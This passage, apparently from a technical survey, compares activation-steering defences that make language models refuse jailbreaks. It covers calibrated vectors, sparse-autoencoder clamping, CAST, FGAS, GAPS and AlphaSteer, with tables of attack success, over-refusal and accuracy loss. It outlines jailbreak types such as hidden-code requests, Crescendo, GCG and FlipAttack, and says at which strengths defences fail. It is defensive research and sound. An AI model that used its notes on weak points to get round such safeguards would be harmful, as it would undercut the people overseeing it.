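|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 81 | 45 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9 | 84.8 | 47.3 | 81 | 43 |
| | Surgical | 82.8 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 80 | 48 |
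| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 20.6 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 96 | 67 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 47.1 | 89.2 | 32.4 | 78 | 56 |
| | Surgical | 80.3 | 72.0 | 27.8 | 66 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | 24.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 79 | 44 |
| | Jailbreak Antidote | 43.9 | 70.8 | 36.8 | 68 | 38 |
| | Surgical | 42.1 | 87.6 | 40.2 | 68 | 41 |

Both methods leave the models far more usable than the plain vector did at high strength, but they also stop fewer attacks. Jailbreak Antidote did best on Llama, where it raised the defence success rate by 29 points and lowered the XSTest score by 8 points, with almost no loss elsewhere. It still stopped none of the requests hidden in a code. On Qwen, it reduced the share of attacks stopped in a set of handwritten jailbreaks from 71% to 5%.

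A calibrated vector might just lower the threshold for refusing by less than the plain vector does. One can check this by calculating d′ from the defence success rate and the share of safe XSTest questions that the model didn't answer. With calibration, d′ rises in five of the six cases, for example from 1.4 to 1.8 for Llama with Jailbreak Antidote and from 0.2 to 1.0 for Gemma with Surgical. It falls slightly for Llama with Surgical. So calibration seems to help these models distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, though usually not by much. This is uncertain because here too the judge may have counted nonsense as a successful defence.

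Steering reduced over-refusal in just one case, Gemma with Surgical, and the defence success rate there was still only 42%. On Qwen, Surgical stopped 80% of attacks, but the model lost 30 points on school mathematics. Sheng and colleagues plotted activations before and after Surgical and found that those for benign prompts still moved considerably. A fairer test of calibration would adjust the plain vector's strength until its defence success rate matched each method's, and then compare the losses.

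### Clamping a feature in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's activations, provides thousands of candidate directions without labelled prompts. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature, scaled by that feature's value. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

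To steer with a feature, an operator clamps it, which means setting it to a fixed value c whatever value the encoder computed. If the feature's normal value is z and its direction is d, and the operator adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the new activation is:

x′ = x + (c − z) d

Clamping therefore also adds a direction, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is. The higher a token's value of z, the less is added. After clamping, the feature has the same value for every token of every prompt, so it no longer carries any information about whether a prompt is harmful. In principle, this could make the model worse at telling harmful and benign prompts apart.

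In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained the autoencoder on the output of the model's sixth layer, with 24,576 features, 32 of them active for each token. They then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. This gave fewer than 100 candidates, which they tested by clamping their activations to 12 on 250 WildGuard prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals of unsafe prompts.

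They then compared clamping this feature to 10 and to 12 with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying. Besides WildGuard and XSTest, they used Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. They also ran GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects:

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
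|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Crescendo attack success rate | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping at 12 nearly eliminates compliance with unsafe WildGuard prompts, but the model also refuses more than two-thirds of the safe ones. Few operators would accept moving from 10 to 12, which prevents compliance with another 5% of the unsafe prompts but makes the model refuse another 28% of the safe ones and lowers its MMLU score by 23 points.

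Clamping made Phi-3 worse at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones on WildGuard, where d′ fell from 1.8 without steering to 1.6 at clamp 10 and 1.3 at clamp 12. The system prompt also lowered d′, to 1.4, but it hardly affected accuracy. It did better than either clamp against Crescendo, although it caused more over-refusal on XSTest. These results give an operator who can write a system prompt little reason to prefer clamping.

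A repeat on Llama 3.1 8B, with a clamp of 2.5, showed the same pattern more mildly. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. O'Brien and colleagues also report that refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%. The 60.65% may be a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K accuracy in the same row and doesn't correspond to a whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

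Using more features doesn't obviously help. For each of their 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten features most associated with it. When they added these averages to Gemma and Llama, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together, as they had with the ordinary directions. In each of three layers of Gemma, almost 900 of the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones were the same for all 11 kinds. This overlap would help explain why different directions have similar effects.

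### Why accuracy falls even without refusals

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether Phi-3 scored lower because it refused some of the questions, and found no refusals in any of the benchmarks. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including subjects unrelated to harm, such as mathematics. The steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. At clamp 12, it scored only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

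The damage also doesn't seem to be specific to refusal. As a control, the team clamped a feature that made Phi-3 bring up Western philosophy, and this could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. In one reply, the model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that the loss of capability comes largely from the steering method rather than from safety itself.

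O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism, but several explanations fit their results. A feature that researchers label "refusal" may also take part in unrelated computations, so clamping it at a high value disturbs those too. They suspect this kind of entanglement, and note that a larger autoencoder might provide more specific features. The size of the change probably matters as well. Clamping alters the activations at every token, and it alters them most where the refusal feature would normally be close to zero, as in a mathematics problem. Because the intervention comes as early as the sixth layer, nearly all of the model's later processing uses the altered activations. A multiple-choice answer depends on small differences between the probabilities of four letters, so altering every token in this way could easily favour one of them.

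Another experiment supports the idea that the size of the clamped value matters. The team clamped two refusal features to low values and tested the model against GCG, an attack that appends a string of optimised characters to a harmful request. With both features at 4, attack success fell from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. With both at 6, attack success fell to 3% and MMLU accuracy fell by 7 points. This is a much better trade-off than clamping one feature to 10 or 12. However, the attack strings were optimised against the unsteered model, which makes them easier to stop.

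O'Brien and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss on safe prompts by steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt or gives an uncertain result.

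## Refusing only when a category is detected

An operator can leave most benign prompts unaffected by adding the refusal direction only when a gate flags the prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built such a gate from the model's activations. Their method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), uses a behaviour vector, which is a refusal direction, and a condition vector, which helps recognise a category of prompt, such as harmful requests or legal questions.

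### Two vectors and a threshold

At each steered layer, CAST changes the activations as follows:

x′ = x + g α v

Here v is the behaviour vector, α is the steering strength, and g is 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it doesn't. When g is 0, the model runs without steering.

To find v, Lee and colleagues took 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models. They combined each instruction with 100 typical refusal openings ("Sorry I can't") and 100 typical helpful openings ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs, and recorded the average activation over the opening words. Both halves of a pair contain the same harmless instruction, so the difference between their activations should reflect refusing rather than harmfulness.

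The condition vector was computed from activations averaged over every token of each prompt. A language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a test set of harmful requests. These were compared with the same number of Alpaca instructions.

Both vectors come from principal component analysis rather than a difference in means. The researchers subtract the midpoint of the two groups from every activation and take the direction along which the results vary most. This direction captures the difference between the groups if that difference is the largest source of variation, but may not otherwise. Lee and colleagues also note that averaging over all tokens may introduce a bias related to prompt length.

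To test a new prompt, CAST projects its activation x onto the condition vector c and computes the cosine similarity between x and that projection, which works out as:

similarity = |x · c| / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function (tanh) before comparing it with x. The gate fires when the similarity is above a threshold θ in some models and below it in others. They use a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold triggers the gate. The search tries every combination across the first half of the model's layers and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. They set the steering strength and the steered layers by hand.

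The gate's settings vary widely between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3 8B, the gate triggers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, it triggers when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558.

The check runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate fires, the model adds v for every token of the reply. The gate therefore can't catch a reply that turns harmful after a prompt that looked safe.

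### Results on harmful and everyday prompts

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. All figures are percentages of prompts refused:

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
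| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

With the gate, Hermes refused more than four times as many harmful prompts as before, while its refusal rate on 500 harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. These results are close to those of models trained heavily for safety. On the same prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful ones and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% and 3.0%.

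The gate improves how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as changing how readily it refuses. In Hermes, d′, a measure of this separation, is about 1.5 without steering, 0.7 with constant steering and 2.9 with the gate. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, constant steering causes about 114 extra refusals of harmless prompts for each extra harmful prompt refused, and gated steering causes about two.

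The test was easy, though. The harmless test prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. The harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, and the harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on it. Lee and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the prompts a threshold is most likely to misclassify.

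The refusal count was also crude. A reply counted as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it a rejection or it contained any of 27 words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "consequences". A reply that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore have counted as a refusal.

### How the gate's errors turn into refusals

Suppose the gate has a false positive rate f. The model refuses a share b of benign prompts without steering and a share s with it. A share f of benign prompts gets the steered model and the rest get the unsteered one, so:

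benign prompts refused = (1 − f) b + f s

With f = 2%, b = 1% and s = 95%, the result is 0.98% + 1.9%, or about 2.9%. Most of these refusals come from the 2% of prompts that the gate flagged by mistake.

The same expression equals b + f(s − b), where the second term is the over-refusal that the defence adds. When s is close to 100%, nearly every false positive becomes an over-refusal, so this increase is roughly f. Stronger steering can't raise it above f, so an operator can use strengths that would be unworkable without a gate.

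For harmful prompts, recall R takes the place of f. If the model refuses a share B of them without steering and S with it:

harmful prompts refused = (1 − R) B + R S

Suppose the gate detects 80% of harmful prompts (R), and the model refuses 98% of harmful prompts with steering (S) and 20% without it (B). The model then refuses 82.4% of harmful prompts overall. Stronger steering can't help with the fifth of harmful prompts that the gate misses.

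Both formulas assume that whether the gate fires on a prompt is independent of whether the model would refuse it, with or without steering. On benign prompts, this assumption probably makes the estimate of over-refusal too high, because a prompt that triggers the gate may be one the model would have refused anyway. In the example above, if the gate flagged every benign prompt that the unsteered model refuses, the total over-refusal rate would be about 1.9% instead of 2.9%.

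On harmful prompts, the error is in the opposite direction and can be much larger. If a model already refuses 80% of harmful prompts and a gate with 80% recall is added, the formula predicts a refusal rate of 94.4% with S = 98%. But if the gate flags exactly the prompts that the model was already refusing, the rate stays at 80%. This is a realistic worry because a jailbreak that works on a model may also evade a gate built from that model's activations.

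Applying the formulas in reverse to Lee and colleagues' results gives estimates of their gates' false positive rates and recall. For Hermes, the estimated false positive rate is about 1.5% and the recall about 81%. For five of the other models, the estimated recall is between 76% and 83%, and the false positive rate ranges from 0.6% for NeuralDaredevil to 7% for Zephyr.

The calculation gives an impossible recall of 159% for Qwen 1.5 32B, because this model refused more harmful prompts with the gate than with constant steering or no steering. Constant steering must have prevented some refusals while causing others, and the gate apparently didn't apply steering to some of the prompts where steering would have prevented a refusal.

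### Rules for several categories

An operator may want a model to refuse particular subjects rather than harmful requests in general. To test refusal by subject, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca instructions so that each one concerned sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. They trained a condition vector for each category by contrasting 700 of its prompts with 3,500 from the other four categories and the original instructions.

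Conditions can be joined with "or", so the model refuses if a prompt meets any of them. Each condition has its own layer and threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, crime planning is checked at layer 3 and hate speech at layer 7. This model already refused much of the hate speech and crime planning, and Lee and colleagues made it refuse legal and health questions too while still answering ordinary instructions. They also combined rules that add refusals with rules that remove them by subtracting v, but these could conflict and weaken the added refusals.

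Joining conditions with "or" also accumulates their false positives. Five gates that each flag 2% of benign prompts together flag 9.6% if their errors are independent. With b = 1% and s = 95%, the over-refusal rate is then about 10%, compared with 2.9% for a single gate.

Reversing the comparison applies the refusal direction to every prompt outside the category. A developer of a health assistant could train one condition vector on health questions and have the model refuse all other prompts. This rule needs no examples of what to refuse, and it extended to subjects missing from the training data, such as gambling and malware.

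With a reversed rule, though, the assistant wrongly refuses any health question that the gate fails to detect. If the gate detected 80% of health questions, the assistant would refuse about a fifth of the questions it was built to answer.

Restricting a model to one category works better for some categories than for others. Lee and colleagues used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how far each category's prompts were from the rest in meaning. The restricted model refused more prompts from other categories when this distance was greater, so restricting it to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions.

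This is to be expected when a gate reduces each prompt to a single number. Requests for legal opinions share vocabulary and subject matter with requests about crime, and many are ordinary, such as a request for three aspects of copyright law. Their scores will overlap with those of neighbouring categories, so any threshold will misclassify some prompts. Telling the model in its prompt which category to answer did worse than CAST in most categories.

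### Why CAST scored zero in mathematics

Sheng and colleagues compared CAST with other defences, and all three models failed every mathematics problem with CAST. The researchers attribute this to the gate. When they plotted the similarity scores for several kinds of prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, most mathematics problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal.

Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, also ran CAST on three models, and only one of them suffered badly in mathematics. The table shows percentages before and after adding CAST. The two teams used different jailbreaks and a different opponent for the AlpacaEval win rate, so only the changes within a row are comparable:

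| Tested by | Model | Defence success rate | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 80.6 | 92.4 → 90.0 | 50.0 → 31.1 | 81 → 0 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 67.3 | 97.2 → 93.6 | 50.0 → 26.9 | 96 → 0 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 73.0 | 82.0 → 76.4 | 50.0 → 24.7 | 79 → 0 |
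| Luo and colleagues | Phi4-mini | 66.4 → 97.6 | 90.0 → 78.8 | 87.5 → 64.5 | 89.3 → 89.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemma3-4B | 44.0 → 98.6 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 90.5 → 66.0 | 84.7 → 24.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 44.0 → 92.2 | 95.2 → 93.6 | 95.0 → 86.0 | 91.3 → 87.0 |

So CAST does not always ruin a model's performance at mathematics. The two studies used different models, and Sheng and colleagues' three may have been unusually vulnerable, but other details suggest that the way they set CAST up caused the damage.

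A misfiring gate can't by itself explain CAST's score of zero. When Sheng and colleagues added their plain refusal vector to every prompt, Llama still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems. A gate that flagged every problem and added the same vector at the same strength should have done no worse. Their version of CAST must have used a more damaging vector or a higher strength, but they say very little about its settings.

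Their AlpacaEval scores also suggest a poorly tuned gate. If a flagged prompt always loses the comparison and an unflagged one wins half the time, as before, the gate would have flagged about 38% of ordinary instructions in Llama and about half in Gemma. Lee and colleagues' gates flagged at most an estimated 7% of such prompts. XSTest scores hardly fell in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but their judge would have counted a garbled answer as compliance.

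The method is still partly at fault. Its grid search looks for the threshold that best separates harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, which doesn't show how other kinds of benign prompts will score. A gate that fires when an activation has low similarity to the condition vector may be especially risky. Low similarity means the two vectors are nearly at right angles, which is normal for unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. Such a gate could therefore fire on a prompt merely because it is unfamiliar. Sheng and colleagues' gate for Llama and Lee and colleagues' gate for Hermes both fired on low similarity.

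Luo and colleagues give an example in which CAST wrongly made the model refuse a word problem about how many grams of crisps fit within a daily calorie target. The refusal described the problem as a request for information about food that could cause harm.

An average false positive rate can hide a failure like this. If mathematics makes up 2% of an operator's traffic, a gate that flags every mathematics problem and nothing else has a false positive rate of 2%. A gate that wrongly flags 2% of requests on every subject has the same rate, but only the first makes the model useless for mathematics. Operators should therefore include mathematics, code and other specialised requests when they choose the threshold, and measure false positives separately for each.

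### Reading the output of the feed-forward step

Luo and colleagues argue that CAST's gate misfires because it reads the residual stream, which mixes information from many layers and tokens. They instead read the output of one layer's feed-forward step before the model adds it to the stream. Earlier research suggests that these steps act like a lookup table of stored knowledge, so a request for a bomb recipe should retrieve much the same knowledge however the user disguises it.

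Their method, FFN-Guided Activation Steering (FGAS), decides whether to steer as follows:

1. Average the feed-forward outputs at one layer over all tokens of the prompt.
2. Reduce the result to 96 numbers with principal component analysis.
3. Compute its cosine similarity to the average harmful prompt and to the average benign prompt.
4. Steer if the harmful similarity minus the benign similarity reaches a threshold.

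They built the two averages from 505 harmful prompts and 505 Alpaca instructions, and chose the layer, the number of dimensions and the threshold with a grid search like CAST's. They then wrapped 100 requests from JailbreakBench in five kinds of jailbreak, including one that turns a request into logical formulas and one that hides it in code. These are the percentages before and after:

| Model | Defence success rate | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU correct | GSM8K correct |
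|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | 66.4 → 97.8 | 90.0 → 86.0 | 87.5 → 83.0 | 66.5 → 66.0 | 89.3 → 89.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.0 → 97.4 | 97.2 → 96.4 | 90.5 → 86.0 | 59.1 → 58.2 | 84.7 → 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 → 98.0 | 95.2 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 91.0 | 74.4 → 73.2 | 91.3 → 91.3 |

In the same study, FGAS stops about as many attacks as CAST, except on Qwen, where it leads by six points. Its main advantage is on benign prompts. Mathematics performance stays intact in all three models, and the AlpacaEval win rate falls by 4 to 4.5 points, compared with 9 to 24.5 for CAST. The AlpacaEval test used only 200 prompts, so a fall of 4.5 points is nine replies. The XSTest figures slightly understate over-refusal because partial refusals counted as answers.

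When Luo and colleagues raised the steering strength on Qwen from 0 to 3, its scores on benign tasks barely changed, as expected from the error arithmetic for a gate with few false positives. A strength of 0.5 was enough to stop the jailbreak that hides requests in code, but the one that uses logical formulas required at least 1.

They also tested FGAS with only the gate switched to the residual stream, and it worked less well. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison with CAST, because CAST differs from FGAS in several ways. For instance, FGAS compares each prompt with both a harmful and a benign average, while CAST measures similarity to a single vector.

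### Gating each number in the vector

A gate can also decide which parts of the activation vector to change. CAST changes every number in the vector once its gate fires. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two more tests for each of these numbers:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + α g kᵢ qᵢ vᵢ

Here i indexes the numbers in the vector, g is the gate for the whole vector, and kᵢ and qᵢ are each 0 or 1. The value of kᵢ is fixed in advance, and is 1 if the i-th number reliably differs between examples of the unwanted and wanted behaviour. With 700 examples of each, that number must be higher in a random unwanted example than in a random wanted one either more than about 61% of the time or less than about 39%.

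Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to each number's values in the unwanted examples and another to its values in the wanted ones. As the model runs, they set qᵢ to 1 only if the number's current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. Otherwise, they leave the number unchanged.

The experiments with GAPS covered reducing toxic language and stopping models from mentioning a given subject, such as babies or football, but not refusal. Each method was used at the strength that worked best without raising the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, by more than 5% or lowering its average probability of the correct MMLU answer by more than 3%. CAST cut the share of toxic replies from Gemma-3 4B to 3.70%, down from 6.52%, and adding GAPS cut it to 2.14%. With a different gate, DSAS, which scales the push instead of switching it on or off, the rate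 was 3.52% without GAPS and 0.48% with it.

The DSAS version with GAPS used almost all of the MMLU allowance. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.586 to 0.569, and perplexity rose by 3%. GAPS therefore produces a larger effect for a similar loss of ability.

FGAS is designed to reduce f, the share of benign prompts flagged. Applied to refusal, GAPS might reduce s, the effect of each false positive, because a benign prompt that triggers the main gate could still have many numbers that look normal and so receive a smaller push. Tests on toxicity can't show whether this would happen. The checks on individual numbers might also weaken the push on a well-disguised jailbreak.

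### A gate for models without standard attention

State-space models such as Falcon-Mamba, a newer kind of language model, carry information between tokens by updating a running summary of the text at every token, rather than by using attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built a gated defence for Falcon-Mamba 7B and for several other designs.

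Their gate is a linear classifier that scores the prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the model adds a refusal direction throughout the reply. The direction is an ordinary difference in means, but like FGAS's gate, it is computed from a layer's new output rather than from the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, attack success with this direction was 6% whether they added it to the layer's output or to the residual stream. With a direction computed from the residual stream, the model's replies broke down into repetitive text.

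They tested jailbreaks that dictate the opening of the reply, assign the model a persona or present the request as fiction, using 200 harmful prompts for each. They measured over-refusal on 100 safe XSTest prompts:

| Measure | Unsteered | Always steered | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, dictated opening | 98.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Attack success, persona | 81.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Attack success, fiction | 87.0% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
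| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 12.0% | 86.0% | 12.0% |

Attack success with a dictated opening was 3.3%, pooled over three repeats. The defence also worked on standard attention models, cutting success for this attack from 98% to 14% in Mistral 7B and from 25% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B. It was less effective on RWKV-6, another design without attention, where success fell from 47.5% to 27.5%.

Bosco and Srinivasan trained the gate to pass XSTest's safe prompts, which may explain why it appears to remove all the side effects of steering. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, which was not in its training data, the gate flagged 21% of benign prompts, and the defended model refused 46.3%. The error rates suggest that the unsteered model probably already refused about a third of these prompts, so the gate added roughly 13 percentage points. The gate never fired on MMLU questions, so the model's score there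 did not change.

The training data also determined whether the gate responded to harm or only to the format of a jailbreak. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained it only on plain prompts, the gates for Mistral and Llama fired on every benign prompt placed in a jailbreak template. Adding benign prompts in templates to the training set fixed this for both models. In Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design, one of two gates still fired on all such prompts after this change.

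CAST had an attack success rate of 100% in the comparison. The version tested replaced CAST's condition vector with the paper's own classifier, so the result reflects on CAST's steering vector alone. Only about a tenth of the replies to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judge counted the incoherent ones as compliance.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tried replacing the steering with a fixed refusal message whenever the same gate fired. The fixed message stopped attacks just as well and refused 47.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, barely more than the 46.3% with steering. It is also simpler, needs no calibration and can't produce nonsense. Gated steering is better only if it is weak enough that the model still answers some of the benign prompts the gate flags by mistake, but steering that weak may also let the model answer some of the harmful ones.

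## Making the size of the push depend on the prompt

A gate gives a prompt that barely crosses its threshold the same push as an obvious attack, and gives a prompt just below the threshold no push at all. Other methods calculate the size of the push from the prompt's own activations, so a borderline prompt can get a small push and a benign one almost none.

### AlphaSteer's matrix

AlphaSteer multiplies each activation vector x by a matrix Δ, which gives that prompt its own steering vector s:

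s = Δx

x′ = x + αs

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ to make Δx close to zero for benign prompts, so that steering changes nothing, and close to the refusal direction r for malicious prompts.

They start with the benign prompts. They record activations for about 14,000 of them, mostly Alpaca instructions, and make each one a column of a matrix B. They then look for directions that these activations don't use. For a direction u of length one, the squared projections of all the benign activations onto u add up to:

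uᵀBBᵀu

If u is an eigenvector of the matrix BBᵀ, this sum is its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of zero means that no benign activation in the sample has any component along u. The directions with this property make up the null space. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, then multiplying a vector by P = UUᵀ removes everything outside the null space. So PB = 0, and Δ = MP maps every benign activation in the sample to zero, whatever M is.

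This leaves M free for the second aim. Let H hold the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts as columns, and let R hold the same number of copies of r. Sheng and colleagues choose the M that minimises:

‖MPH − R‖² + μ‖MP‖²

The first term is large when the push on malicious prompts is far from r. The second keeps the numbers in the matrix small, so that the matrix doesn't fit quirks of those 2,000 prompts, and μ sets the weight of this second term. This is regularised least squares, which has an exact solution. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole calculation takes about 90 seconds.

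The solution is simpler than the matrix suggests. Because every column of R is the same vector, Δ always reduces to a single list of numbers, w, multiplied by r:

Δx = (w · x) r

AlphaSteer therefore pushes every prompt along the ordinary refusal direction, and the learned part only sets how far. The score w · x is zero for benign prompts in the sample and roughly 1 for malicious ones. Storing w instead of Δ would cut the multiplications per token at each steered layer from about 17 million to about 8,000.

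Unlike constant steering, AlphaSteer can change how prompts rank by refusal score. It raises each score by α(w · x)‖r‖, which differs between prompts, so a jailbreak that scored below a benign prompt before steering can score above it afterward.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose that activations have three numbers instead of 4,096, and that the third is zero for every benign prompt in the sample. The null space is then the third axis. Suppose also that least squares gives a Δ that maps one unit along this axis to 2r, so w = (0, 0, 2). With α = 1, different prompts get these pushes:

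| Prompt | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, in the sample | (3, 1, 0) | none |
| Benign, new but similar | (3, 1, 0.05) | 0.1r |
| Malicious | (1, 2, 0.5) | r |
| Benign, of an unfamiliar kind | (2, 1, 0.5) | r |
| Jailbreak that looks benign | (1, 2, 0) | none |

The first two numbers have no effect on the push, however large they are. The last two rows show how the method can fail. It flags anything that lies along w and outside the benign sample's usual directions, even if it is harmless, and it misses an attack that stays within those directions.

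### Why benign prompts still get a small push

In a real model, the eigenvalues fall quickly towards zero, but many are small rather than exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. In Llama, this makes about 2,460 of the 4,096 directions available for steering. Benign test activations have 1–4% of their squared length in these directions, depending on the layer, and Δ can act only on that part.

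Treating more directions as free gives the method more room to detect attacks, but it also exposes more of each benign activation. Sheng and colleagues varied this share on Llama. All figures are percentages:

| Directions treated as free | Defence success rate | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8 | 92.8 | 50.9 | 81 |
| 30 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 49.9 | 80 |
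| 60 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| 90 | 97.9 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 78 |
| 99 | 98.8 | 78.0 | 34.3 | 33 |

A share of 30% works about as well as the 60% they used. At 99%, almost nothing protects benign prompts, and the results start to resemble those of the plain vector.

The protection for benign prompts also depends on how many of them are sampled. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered 58% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 91%. With 1,000, it stopped 99.7% of attacks but solved only 46% of the GSM8K problems. A small sample misses some of the directions that ordinary prompts use, so Δ treats those directions as signs of an attack.

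The sample doesn't have to include every subject, though. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from it, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84%, Gemma's fell from 79% to 78% and Qwen's from 95% to 91%. Mathematics problems mostly use directions that other benign prompts also use. An operator can't predict from the text whether the sample covers a new kind of prompt, and would have to measure how much of the prompt's activations it covers.

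### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues ran the same tests as for the plain vector. Each cell shows the percentage before and after adding AlphaSteer, and the last column averages the four benign tests:

| Model | Defence success rate | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correct | MATH500 correct | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 91.9 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 81 → 84 | 45 → 46 | 67.1 → 67.3 |
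| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 96 → 95 | 67 → 65 | 77.6 → 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 98.2 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 50.0 → 48.5 | 79 → 79 | 44 → 43 | 63.8 → 62.4 |

The models keep nearly all their usefulness and stop almost as many attacks as they do with the plain vector. d′, calculated from the defence success rate and the XSTest column, rises from 1.4 to 2.8 for Llama, from 1.1 to 3.6 for Qwen and from 0.2 to 2.9 for Gemma. It rose much less with the calibrated vectors that Sheng's team tested. The training data included none of the seven kinds of jailbreak in the test.

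The weakest result is Llama's 63% on requests hidden in a code, but this figure depends on the judge. GPT-4o, the main judge, counted a reply as safe only if the model refused. The harm classifier Llama Guard 3 counted every reply to the coded requests as safe, even those from the unsteered model. By its count, unsteered Llama stopped 71% of all attacks and AlphaSteer raised this to 99.3%, a gain of 28 points instead of the 44 measured with GPT-4o.

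The strength still needs calibrating. Sheng and colleagues used 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. They also tested FlipAttack, which scrambles a request by reversing its characters or words. Llama stopped at most 15% of the prompts from three FlipAttack variants at a strength of 0.4, and 84–100% at 0.5. An operator who chose 0.4 after testing on easier attacks would have had little protection against these variants.

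AlphaSteer also worked on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, where it raised defence success to 98% and 94%. Sheng and colleagues state that its effectiveness on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

### AdaSteer can also push towards answering

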